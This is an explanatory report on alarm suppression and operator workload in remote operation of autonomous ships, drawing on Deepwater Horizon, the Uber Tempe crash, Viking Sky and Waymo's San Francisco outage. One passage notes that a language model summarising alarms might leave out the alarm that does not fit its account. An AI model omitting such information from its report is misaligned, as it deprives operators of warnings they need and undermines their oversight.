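Some of the remaining alarms may mean the same thing to the operator but have no cause-and-effect order that the system can use. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (IEC, 2022), a guideline on applying IMO's bridge alert standards, allows alerts to be merged if they have the same consequences and require the same advice. The resulting functional alert shows the crew how the problem affects the ship's operation, while fault-finding details go to a separate display for maintainers.

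The three alerts from the salt-covered camera lens mentioned earlier would pass this test. A single functional alert would report that the ship's view to starboard is impaired and advise the operator to check the radar.

Grouping fails when the consequences change after the alerts have merged. An operator may be able to work without one of four cameras but not without all four. If the group alert is already lit when the fourth camera fails, the system may only add a line to a list that the operator has stopped reading. The group alert should sound again whenever a new failure makes the consequences worse.

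### Shelving by hand

Rules written in advance will miss some nuisance alarms, so operators need a way to remove these themselves. Shelving moves a single alarm from the main list to a separate one and prevents it from returning until the operator restores it or a time limit expires. The Directorate treats shelving as a "last resort". It would require operators to record a reason each time and to have special authority to shelve important alarms, and it would keep shelved alarms visible as symbols on the process displays.

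Engineers can also find alarms that need fixing by checking which ones operators shelve often. If engine operators shelve the same bilge alarm on every crossing, the alarm needs a deadband, a mask or a new sensor.

An operator can shelve the wrong alarm or forget that an alarm is shelved, and the next shift may not check the list of shelved alarms. Even so, shelving is much safer than a "silent control room" function, which mutes or reduces all alarm sounds for a limited time during a severe upset. The Directorate objects that this function lets operators abandon an unusable alarm system without fixing what made it unusable. If a plant has one, safety-critical alarms must still sound.

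### One generator, twelve alarms

Suppose the engine operator did not get to ship B's oil alert in time, and generator 2 shuts itself down at 14:20. Generator 1 is on standby, and batteries keep the computers, steering and radio link running. Within a minute, the ship's systems produce twelve raw alarms. The table applies the rules in order, using invented details.

| Rule | Raw alarms affected | Alarms left |
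|---|---|---|
| None | | 12 |
| Signal validation | Generator 2 oil level high, reading 130% | 11 |
| Deadband | Generator 2 coolant temperature high, second and third time | 9 |
| Delay timer | Steering pressure low, for one second | 8 |
| State mask | Generator 1 coolant flow low, while on standby | 7 |
| Known cause | Generator 2 voltage low; cooling pump stopped; generator 2 coolant temperature high, first time | 4 |
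| Grouping | Generator 2 shut down on low oil pressure; main switchboard dead; propulsion motor stopped; ship losing speed | 1 |

The operator gets a single alert: "Ship B: No propulsion since 14:20. Generator 2 shut down, low oil pressure. Start generator 1." The four alarms in the last row merge because they have the same consequence, a drifting ship, and the same remedy. Without the rules, the operator would have had more alarms in one minute than the ten-minute limit in IChemE's example of a flood.

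The system reports the impossible oil reading to a technician as a sensor fault. When the operator starts generator 1, the system stops masking its coolant flow alarm, and if the flow is still low after a few seconds, a second alert appears. The steering alarm would also have appeared if the pressure had stayed low.

A much cruder rule, which shows the first alarm after a generator failure and withholds all others for a minute, would remove the same number of alarms. If a fire started near the generator at 14:20:30, that rule would hide the fire alarm. The rules in the table would let it through because no list names it as a consequence of a generator failure. The number of alarms removed is therefore a poor measure of a suppression system. A test also has to add an unrelated fault during the flood and check that its alarm reaches the operator.

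### Matching a flood to past ones

Engineers have to write all these masks, lists and groups by hand and revise them whenever the equipment changes. Methods that learn from recorded alarms could save some of this work.

One approach compares a new alarm flood with past floods whose causes engineers have already established. It takes a sequence of alarms with their times and returns the most similar past flood, with its diagnosis. The simplest measure of similarity is the number of alarm types the two floods share, divided by the number in either. If a new flood has 12 types, a stored one has 10 and they share 9, the similarity is 9/13, or 69%. Better measures also consider order and timing, because a pump that stops before the power fails suggests a different cause from one that stops afterwards. *A Selective Temporal Hamming distance to find patterns* (2025) proposes such a measure for large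 records of state changes. The measure builds on the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two sequences differ.

Matching an alarm flood against past floods can only recognise what has happened before. A new ship has no alarm floods on record, although identical ships could share a library. Two simultaneous faults may produce a flood that resembles neither fault's stored pattern. The closest match may also be poor, so the system needs a minimum similarity below which it gives no diagnosis. It would be safer still to show the match to the operator as a suggestion and leave the alarms visible until an engineer has turned the pattern into a suppression rule.

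### Tracing causes through a model

A model of the equipment can help with alarm floods that nobody has seen before. Engineers draw the equipment as a network of arrows from causes to effects. On ship B, arrows run from generator 2 to the main switchboard, from there to the cooling pump and the propulsion motor, and from the pump to the coolant temperature. Starting at any active alarm, the software follows the arrows backwards until it reaches an alarm with no other active alarm behind it. From "Coolant temperature high", it goes back through the pump and the switchboard to the generator. The software then shows the generator alarm and withholds the rest, except for key alarms.

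The trace ends at the first fault that a sensor can report. If a clogged filter with no sensor caused the low oil pressure, the software will identify the generator as the cause. Loops are harder to handle. The generator powers the pump and the pump cools the generator, so either can cause the other to fail, and only the order of events shows which failed first.

Drawing the network takes expertise, so researchers have tried to infer it from alarm records. *LMT* (2026) presents a statistical method that learns causes from the text of alarms. Its case study used 97 alarms from one week of running a fleet of machines that handle computer chips during testing. The data set was small because a machine often stops after one alarm and an operator fixes the problem before it restarts. A ship can't always stop this way, and its alarms pile up, so success on such short sequences would be weak evidence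 that the method can handle a flood of alarms at sea. The cascades that matter most for suppression are rare but dangerous, and a week's records from an ordinary voyage might contain none.

### Filters that learn which alarms matter

Telephone networks have sorted alarms automatically for longer than ships have. According to *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026), Jakobson and Weissman introduced the grouping of related network alarms, and Costa and colleagues later used rules to sort and prioritise them. More recently, Asres and colleagues trained software to predict from the recent alarm history whether an alarm would lead to a formal trouble ticket. A centre could suppress alarms that are unlikely to lead to one. The 2026 paper criticises all this work for accepting the original alarm thresholds and working around their faults. A badly set limit on a ship would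 cause the same problem, and correcting it may remove the need for a filter.

Trouble tickets are also an imperfect record of which alarms mattered. Any true alarms that technicians ignored would have produced no tickets, so the software would learn to suppress them.

Hospitals have trained filters on whether the patient's condition was real, which is a better standard. A heart monitor may report a dangerous rhythm because an electrode has come loose. If a separate blood pressure signal shows a regular pulse at the same time, the alarm is probably false. The 2023 review reports that one such algorithm reduced heart-rhythm alarms by an average of 47% in records from 447 adults. Another, based on machine learning, suppressed 90.3% of false alarms for a fast heartbeat. A ship could compare radar and cameras in a similar way.

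Designers have to weigh the false alarms a filter suppresses against the true ones it also suppresses. In the earlier example of 100,000 encounters, the collision software raised 99 true alerts and 999 false ones. Suppose a filter suppressed 90% of the false alerts and 5% of the true ones. About 100 false and 94 true alerts would remain, so the share that is true would rise from 9% to 48%, but missed dangers would rise from 1 in 100 to 6 in 100. The filter would remove about 900 false alarms and add 5 misses, so it is worth using only if a miss is less than about 180 times as bad as a false alarm. Few people would accept that ratio for a collision at sea, though they might for a tank that is slow to fill. The filter would be easier to justify if operators answered more of the true alarms when there were fewer false ones.

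*A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes software that used sound and vibration alarms to judge whether a production machine was running normally. In 14 cases from March and April, the software missed 2 of 10 real problems and raised 1 false alarm in 4 healthy cases. The paper calls this acceptable, but with only ten real problems, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

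*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely designed the disturbances as attacks and allowed each detector a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which at one check a second would mean about 86 false positives a day. On the simulator, at the second of four levels of severity, the classical detectors caught everything on six of the seven disturbances. The neural-network detectors missed at most 11% on two of the seven. On data from the real facility, detection rates fell unevenly across detectors and disturbances, and the neural networks did worst.

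Both studies tested detectors, which raise alarms. A suppression filter screens alarms that another system has already raised, so its miss rate may differ. But it would face the same change from simulated to real data, and Blakely's result is a strong reason to distrust a filter tested only on simulated ships. The detection rates also fell unevenly, so a designer can't correct for the change by subtracting a fixed percentage.

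Learned filters are also hard to reconcile with the Directorate's requirement that operators understand why some alarms are hidden and others are not. Operators can read the reason for a mask in one line, such as "withheld because generator 1 is on standby", but a score of 0.03 from a neural network doesn't tell them why an alarm was hidden. As a compromise, software can search the alarm log for candidates, such as two alarms that nearly always occur together, and engineers can write and test a rule for each one they accept.

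A language model could read the alarm list and write a fluent summary of what is happening instead of giving a bare score, but it might omit the one alarm that doesn't fit the rest of its account. In *OperAItor*, the agents receive alarms as information, and acknowledging an alarm neither changes the process nor releases a protective interlock, an automatic block on unsafe operation. A model used for suppression at sea could have similar limits. It would summarise the alarms that the fixed rules had let through but could not withhold any of them, and the summary would state how many of those alarms it had left out.

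## What suppression can hide, and how it is kept in check

A suppression rule is a prediction that the operator won't need a particular alarm. When the prediction is wrong, the rule can hide an alarm that matters. Three accidents and a slip at a particle accelerator show different ways an operator can end up without a useful warning. In all three accidents, sensors had picked up signs of trouble beforehand.

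### Gas alarms on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico spread over the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon* and exploded, killing eleven people. Detectors had set off gas alarms on the bridge, but the general alarm, which sends everyone on board to their emergency stations, did not sound until the explosions. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011), the detectors could not trigger the general alarm, so someone had to sound it by hand.

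Under standard procedure, the officer on watch was to sound the general alarm once two detectors had gone off. The bridge crew acknowledged several gas alarms, but nobody sounded the general alarm. The officer later explained, "It was a lot to take in."

The crew had also set some detectors to "inhibited", so they reported gas on the control panel without sounding an alarm. The rig's chief electronics technician testified that this was standard practice, to stop false alarms from waking people at night. He also testified that the system had been inhibited for a year, according to PBS NewsHour's *Oil Rig Alarm System Was Disabled Before Explosion, Technician Says* (2010). Transocean, the rig's owner, disputed the criticism in a statement quoted in Fox News' *Rig worker fire alarm system on gulf rig disabled before oil spill*, calling the arrangement "not a safety oversight" and saying that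 the bridge monitored the alarms.

The inhibited alarms did not cause the blowout, and gCaptain's *Critical Alarms* (2010), a defence of the crew in a shipping publication, argues that they affected only the response to it. An automatic general alarm might not have given people much more time, since the Coast Guard puts the first gas alarms and the first explosion both at about 21:50. But without one, everyone else on board depended on one already overloaded officer to warn them.

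Designers could have reduced the crew's false alarms without silencing detectors by having software apply the two-detector rule that the officer was supposed to apply. If each of two neighbouring detectors gives a false alarm on one night in 30, independently of the other, both will do so on the same night about once in 900 nights, or two and a half years. The rule would work less well if the same welding fumes could set off both detectors.

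An alarm should not be suppressed if missing it could be catastrophic, and it should sound for everyone who has to act on it. In a remote operations centre, if a fire alarm appears only on the engine operator's screen, the bridge operator could unknowingly steer the burning ship into a narrow channel.

### One second in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash.

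| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", then to "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Found that steering around her was no longer possible, and began to suppress braking | Looking down |
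| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and began to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Took the steering wheel |

Uber called the one-second delay "action suppression". It worried that the car would brake or swerve violently for hazards that did not exist, so the software waited while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the software could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

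That second probably made less difference than it seems. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation, if the car had started braking within those limits 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have been travelling at 30 to 35 mph. An alert at the same 1.2-second point would have reached the operator only about 0.2 seconds before she looked up anyway.

The software had lost more time earlier because it discarded the object's tracking history whenever the classification changed. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman crossing the road as a new object that was standing still. A delay timer that restarts after every brief return to normal has a similar weakness. If the software had alerted the operator at the third change of classification, she would have had nearly four seconds' warning. Such a rule might also produce many false alerts, and Uber would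 have had to measure how many. After the crash, the company changed the software to keep the tracking history.

Uber also treated emergency braking and alerting the operator alike, although needless braking can cause a rear-end crash and a needless beep only draws a glance from the operator. By the threshold formula, a beep is justified at a much lower probability of danger than hard braking is. It may be reasonable to hold back an automatic action when the system is unsure, but the operator then needs the alert more.

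Uber built its test car from a Volvo that came with its own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber's set-up turned both off during self-driving and did not fully replace them. The NTSB concluded that this had removed "a layer of safety redundancy". For the same reason, a suppression rule should leave any independent warning system running.

Investigators could work all this out because the car had recorded its sensor data, classifications and planned actions, which Uber played back for them. A system that suppresses an alert should therefore still log the original measurement, the time, and the rule that withheld the alert.

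### Eighteen alarms that cleared by themselves

On the morning of the *Viking Sky* blackout, the crew in the engine control room received 18 brief oil alarms and acknowledged them all. No rule suppressed any of these alarms. According to Porathe, the generators then raised no alarms until 13:37, when an alarm from one of them indicated trouble from low oil pressure. The first generator shut down at 13:45, and the ship lost all power at 13:58.

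A ten-second delay timer would have seemed reasonable on a rolling ship, but it would probably have hidden all of the morning's alarms. Leaving the timer out isn't enough, though, because the crew received all the alarms and the ship still continued its voyage.

A better rule would count brief alarms even while withholding them. Suppose the system alerts the engineers after five low-oil alarms in an hour. The 18 alarms came between five and nine o'clock, an average of 4.5 an hour, so at least one of those hours had five or more. The alert would have come by nine, more than four and a half hours before the first pressure alarm. The count would have to include all the generators, because any one generator might not have reached five in an hour.

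This rule would produce few false alarms in calm weather. If harmless slopping caused one brief alarm an hour on average, at random times, five or more would fall within the same clock hour about once every 11 days. In heavy seas the brief alarms would bunch together and trigger the rule more often, but a low oil level is also more dangerous then.

Clearer wording could also help. An alert that reads "Oil level low five times in the past hour, three generators" gives an engineer more reason to check the oil than a fifth copy of the same brief alarm. We can't know whether the crew would have added oil in time with that wording.

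### Bypasses that outlast their purpose

Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory, runs accelerators whose operators bypass certain alarms to suit the experiment in progress. *Human-System Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (Hill, Kovesdi and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 of these operators. They had to remember which alarms they had bypassed and had no proper resource to check against, so those who bypassed many alarms kept their own lists. One operator forgot about bypassing an alarm until they noticed the system behaving irregularly. Such a mistake can cause a minor delay or, at worst, a beam failure. This account is an interview anecdote with no investigation behind it, but the mistake it describes is easy to make.

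The crew of *Deepwater Horizon* had left a bypass in place for much longer. The control panel for the blowout preventer, the equipment meant to seal the well, was in an enclosure with raised air pressure to keep gas out. If the pressure fell, a safety system cut the panel's power. Opening the panel's doors could trigger this shutdown, so the crew bypassed it. A colleague told the chief electrician that it had "been in bypass for five years". The bypass affected an automatic shutdown rather than an alarm, but it too began as a way to avoid a nuisance.

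Hill and colleagues recommend replacing Fermilab's bypasses with customisable alarms, so that the system tracks special conditions for the operator. On a ship, this would mean tying a mask to a measured state, such as shaft speed, wherever possible.

If no sensor can detect the state, the mask needs an expiry time. Suppose the engine operator masks ship B's high bilge alarm for four hours while technicians test the sensor in port. If the operator forgets to remove the mask, the alarm stays hidden for at most four hours. The mask also has to expire while there is still time to deal with the hidden condition. Uber's action suppression expired, but it lasted for 1 of the last 1.2 seconds before the crash.

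An alarm that is still active when its mask expires should sound as if it were new. Operators may get into the habit of renewing a mask without checking it, so the system could require an engineer to approve the third renewal.

Operators also need to know what the system is suppressing. Seven months before the *Deepwater Horizon* accident, auditors working for BP found several active faults and a "fire and gas override" on a panel in the drillers' cabin. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, these conditions had disabled the fire and gas detection system, but the driller and assistant driller on duty didn't know about them. Displaying the information on the panel in front of them was not enough to make them aware of it.

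A remote operations centre could require the incoming operator to accept each active mask at the start of a shift. An entry might read: "Ship B, bilge level high. Masked since 13:10 for sensor test. Mask ends 17:10. Alert withheld three times, last at 14:02." If the test had finished before 14:02, the operator would have a reason to check the bilge.

### Testing a rule before anyone relies on it

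Engineers can start by running old sensor readings from logged incidents through the proposed rule and listing the alarms it would have withheld. They then compare this list with what happened next, including any repairs, near misses or accidents. They need the original readings because a log of only the alarms operators saw can't show how a different limit or timer would have worked.

Comparing suppressed alarms with later events is essential. If engineers replayed only the morning of the *Viking Sky* blackout, a ten-second timer would appear to have removed 18 nuisance alarms. They would see the problem only if they replayed the afternoon too. They should also hold back some incidents for testing, since a rule adjusted until it handles ten known incidents may fail on a new one.

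A replay can't show what operators would have done with fewer alarms, and it contains only faults that have already occurred. Testers can cover other faults by injecting them into a simulator or, where it is safe, into real equipment. They should test each mask in the states where it applies, in the states where it doesn't, and during the change from one to the other. The table covers these cases for ship B's mask on the low coolant flow alarm, which applies while generator 1 is on standby.

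| Injected condition | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Low flow on standby | No alert, but an entry in the log |
| Low flow develops while the generator is running | Alert |
| Flow is still low a few seconds after the generator starts | Alert when the mask lifts |
| Generator is running, but its speed sensor reads zero | Alert for conflicting readings; flow alarm not masked |
| Fire near the generator while the mask is active | Fire alarm sounds as usual |

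The fourth test catches a mask that relies on a single faulty sensor. The software could pass this test by checking whether the generator is producing power. Testers also need to try masks in combination, because two masks that work separately may together hide every sign of a fault. Twenty masks form 190 pairs, which is manageable, but they can be on or off in more than a million combinations.

Next come simulator trials with operators, which Hill and colleagues require before an alarm system goes into use and recommend running in upset conditions. If an alarm comes with a deadline, the trials must show that the time available is reliably greater than the time operators need. An average is not enough to show this. If operators have six minutes and typically need four, the alarm would still come too late for the one in ten who might need eight.

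Some simulator trials should include a mask that wrongly hides an alarm, to test whether operators notice the problem from other displays or from the list of suppressed alarms. The results will probably overstate how often operators would notice in real work, because people in a simulator expect something to go wrong within the hour, while an operator on an ordinary night shift may not have seen a serious fault for months.

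### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a suppression system comes through every test without hiding an alarm that mattered. Its true miss rate may still not be zero. If it misses a share *p* of the alarms that matter, the probability of no misses in *n* independent trials is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set this probability to 5%:

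(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the upper limit on the miss rate at 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Trials without a miss | Approximate limit (3/*n*) | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
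| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.10% |

Showing that a system misses fewer than one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. A single miss raises the number to about 4,700. Only situations that need an alarm count as trials, so months of uneventful sailing add nothing. In the earlier collision example, the three ships together have 600 encounters a day, of which one in 1,000 is dangerous, so collecting 3,000 dangerous encounters would take nearly 14 years. Total power failures are presumably far rarer.

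A simulator can run 3,000 injected faults quickly, but they may not be independent. Three thousand slightly altered copies of one generator failure are closer to a single trial than to 3,000. The limit also applies only to the mix of faults the testers chose. If they ran 100 kinds of fault 30 times each, the limit for any one kind is about 10%. In trials with people, 20 operators who each face five hidden alarms also do not provide 100 independent trials, because an operator who misunderstands the mask may miss all five.

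Even a good test result may not justify a filter. Suppose the filter in the earlier collision example, which removed about 900 false alarms, had no misses in 100 independent trials. It could still hide up to 3% of the 99 true alerts, or about three. If it hid three, the filter would be worth using only if a miss were less than about 300 times as bad as a false alarm.

Another reason to exempt the most dangerous alarms from suppression is that a very low miss rate is hard to prove. Engineers can directly check a short list of alarms that the software can never withhold, along with the code that enforces it. They still have to test that code, but they don't need thousands of accidents to estimate how often a filter would misjudge one.

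### Auditing what the system withheld

Testing can't cover everything, so someone has to review the suppressed alarms once the system is in use. The most informative reviews start from known problems. After every repair, near miss or unexpected manoeuvre, an engineer can search the preceding day's log for withheld alarms that might have warned of it. The engineer can also look for masks that have been active for a long time or keep withholding the same alarm.

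A random sample can reveal problems that nobody has noticed, but it can also miss rare ones. Suppose a centre withholds 10,000 alarms a month and an engineer finds nothing wrong in a random 300. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 1% of the withheld alarms, or 100 a month, could still have mattered. The engineer should therefore check more of the alarms with serious possible consequences and fewer of those for problems like a slow-filling tank.

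Keeping records doesn't ensure that anyone looks at them. The NTSB found that Uber could review afterwards how its test operators had behaved, but rarely did. An audit doesn't ensure repairs, either. In September 2009, a BP audit of *Deepwater Horizon* found damaged escape ladders and set a six-month deadline for fixing them. Six days before the explosion, another inspection found that the ladders still needed replacing. Each audit finding therefore needs a named person and a deadline, and if the deadline passes, the mask should stay off until someone has reviewed it.

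## One operator, many vehicles: priority, routing and waiting time

Even an alert that deserves attention may have to wait while the operator finishes work on another ship. The earlier collision example allowed the operator six minutes to respond, but assumed that they could start at once. Each minute of waiting adds a quarter of a mile to the distance at which the software has to raise the alert.

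### Alerts as a queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a first estimate of the delay. Suppose one operator supervises *N* vehicles, each vehicle raises *r* alerts an hour, and each alert takes *s* hours to handle. The operator is then busy for a share of the time equal to

*u* = *Nrs*

In the simplest model, alerts arrive at random, most take little time but a few take much longer, and the operator handles them in order of arrival. The mean wait before the operator starts on an alert is

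*us* / (1 − *u*)

The table applies this to ships that each raise two alerts an hour, with an average of three minutes' work per alert.

| Ships | Alerts per hour | Share of time busy | Mean wait | Alerts that wait more than six minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 30% | 1.3 min | 7% |
| 5 | 10 | 50% | 3 min | 18% |
| 6 | 12 | 60% | 4.5 min | 27% |
| 8 | 16 | 80% | 12 min | 54% |
| 9 | 18 | 90% | 27 min | 74% |

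Going from three ships to six adds about three minutes to the mean wait, but going from six to nine adds more than 22 minutes. A company that adds ships one at a time may therefore see little change until it is close to the operator's limit. Even with nine ships, the operator has six free minutes in an average hour. The waits are long because alerts bunch together by chance, and an operator with so little spare time takes hours to clear the backlog.

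The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. If every alert took exactly three minutes, the waits would be half as long. The model also assumes that a ship keeps raising alerts at the same rate while it waits for an answer. If it raised no more alerts while waiting, the mean wait with nine ships would be only about four minutes. A ship that sails on can develop an engine fault while a traffic alert is still unanswered, so its case lies between these two assumptions about waiting ships.

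### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers have a simpler measure, called fan-out, of how many vehicles one person can handle:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator must spend on it when it needs attention. If each ship can run for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, the fan-out, or the number of ships one operator can handle, is ten. While the operator deals with one ship, the other nine use up their neglect time.

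Ten such ships would raise 20 alerts an hour and keep the operator busy 100% of the time. At that load, the queueing formula gives an infinite wait. Fan-out is therefore an upper limit that an operator could reach only if the ships needed attention in perfect rotation, and a centre has to stay well below it.

The estimate is also sensitive to its inputs. If the operator needs an extra minute to reorient after switching ships, the fan-out falls from 10 to 7.75. Neglect time depends on the surroundings and on what the company considers acceptable. A ship that can run unattended for 27 minutes in open water might manage only five in the Kattegat, which would reduce the fan-out to 2.7 and leave the operator unable to keep up with even three ships.

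### Alarm-rate limits from process plants

Process plants limit the number of alarms each operator receives. Under both ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191, an average of about one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable, and about one every five minutes is the most an operator can manage. ISA-18.2 also sets a target of no more than about 1% of hours with over 30 alarms, so 30 an hour, the figure Lloyd's Register used for crewed ships, would be unusually high for a plant.

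These limits are based mainly on control-room experience and on judgement about how long an operator needs to notice an alarm, diagnose the problem and respond. They do not come from experiments with people supervising several vehicles. ISA-18.2 presents its figures as approximate targets that depend on the process, the displays and the operator's skill.

The workload that a rate limit allows depends on how long each alert takes to handle. At three minutes per alert, 12 alerts an hour keep the operator busy 60% of the time, and the mean wait is 4.5 minutes. If each alert takes six minutes, like the collision, even six an hour produce a mean wait of nine minutes, and an operator can't keep up with 12. The limit applies per operator, not per vehicle, so three ships with the same operator would have to share the 12 alerts.

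### When many vehicles call at once

The queueing model assumes that an alert from one vehicle doesn't make an alert from another more likely. If five ships each raise two alerts an hour independently, all five will raise one within the same clock minute about once every 46 years. A storm, a satellite outage or a faulty software update could trigger alerts from all five at once on any day.

When *N* alerts reach an idle operator together, the mean wait is

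(*N* − 1) × *s* / 2

If every ship raises an alert at once and one operator spends three minutes on each, the average wait is six minutes with five ships and 43.5 minutes with 30. Such an event barely changes the monthly average, so a company that sets its staffing by the monthly figure gets no warning of it. A failure in the centre itself may also be the cause. The MASS Code calls for alerts about power, software and communication failures there, any of which could affect every ship under supervision.

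### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had this problem on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote assistance agent before proceeding, and it waits at the junction until the agent answers.

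According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests and then a backlog.

The timeline below combines Waymo's filing to California's utilities regulator (2026) with the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

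| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | First traffic-signal outages |
| About 15:00 | Waymo begins returning some cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests begin to far exceed their usual volume |
| 17:14 | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo then blocks; it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 17:32 | The city tells driverless-car companies to avoid the area around a fire |
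| 17:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo about a car blocking a street near that fire |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | Incident reports to the city reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car ended up driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transport authority, SFCTA (2026), both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the figure in the filing is for stops, about two per car on average. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

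Waymo has not published how many requests it received or how long agents took to answer them, but invented figures can show how such a backlog forms. Suppose 70 agents serve 800 cars, and each request takes a minute. If each car sends one request an hour, the agents are busy 19% of the time. If each car instead needs an answer after every five minutes of driving, the queue grows until cars wait about five and a half minutes for an agent. It levels off there only because stopped cars send no new requests. The cars then spend more than half their time standing at junctions.

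A second queue formed on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo also attributed the hotline's slow answers to the surge in requests. The overload that had helped to block streets therefore also delayed the people trying to clear them. A company can prevent this by reserving some staff for the hotline, even when cars are waiting.

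The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Its agencies acknowledge that they can't easily separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut, and that their staff put emergency work ahead of reporting. The figures are therefore more reliable as evidence that the stopped cars caused serious trouble than as a measure of how much trouble they caused.

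Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed in pictures of the outage that stopped robotaxis were also blocking one another. He points out that some cars may have to move before others can, which is hard to arrange if the company treats each car as independent. The car that has waited longest may therefore be the wrong one to help first, because another car may be blocking it.

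Waymo has since made several changes:

- An internal alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.
- Staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.
- The company says it has improved its staffing for major incidents. At a city hearing in March 2026, it could not say how many people it had added.
- It has created a triage system for deciding which operational problems to handle first.

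Marking the region probably helps most, because one human decision replaces many nearly identical requests. But if that decision is wrong, it affects every car in the region, including one at a junction where a police officer is directing traffic. The surge alert helps managers act sooner, but requests did not surge until about 5 p.m., five hours after the first signals failed. An alert based on the number of dark signals might have given managers more time.

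Neither measure is likely to help with a different kind of disruption. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED (2026). A general surge alert would have to count stopped cars by location, regardless of why they stopped.

### How many vehicles per operator

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. Since some of the fleet is presumably parked or charging, each agent probably has fewer than 43 active cars. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026) reports that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the requirement.

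These ratios describe different jobs. Waymo's agents answer requests and do not continuously monitor any car, while the bridge operator in the SAFEMASS concept supervises the navigation of three ships. Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per agent is therefore not evidence that one person could supervise 43 ships.

A ratio is also a poor measure of workload without the number of requests per vehicle. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), all seven driverless-vehicle companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote operators intervene. One of them, the trucking company Aurora (2026), also gave no figure when the senator asked for any policy on the ratio of operators to vehicles.

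At Waymo's ratio of 70 agents to 3,000 cars, the formula for *u* allows each car an average of about 0.7 requests an hour, if requests take a minute and agents should be busy no more than half the time. Human Progress argues that so few agents could not cover the fleet unless the software handled the vast majority of situations alone. That is a fair inference about an ordinary day, but it doesn't show how much spare capacity there is for a bad one. *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that Missy Cummings, a researcher at George Mason University, sees the outage as a reason to regulate how companies use remote assistance.

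From 1 July 2026, California law requires driverless-vehicle companies to staff a phone line on which emergency services can reach a person within 30 seconds. Meeting this limit takes far more spare capacity than keeping the average wait short. In the single-operator model, if an agent spends half the time on three-minute calls, 46% of callers wait longer than 30 seconds.

### Which alert comes first

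When alerts have to wait, priority rules determine which ones wait longest. Under the simplest rule, the operator finishes the current alert and then takes the most urgent one in the queue. The table applies this rule to the overloaded operator with 18 alerts an hour, using the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's recommended mix of priorities.

| Priority | Share of alerts | Mean wait in order of arrival | Mean wait by priority |
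|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | 27 min | 2.8 min |
| Medium | 15% | 27 min | 3.4 min |
| Low | 80% | 27 min | 33 min |

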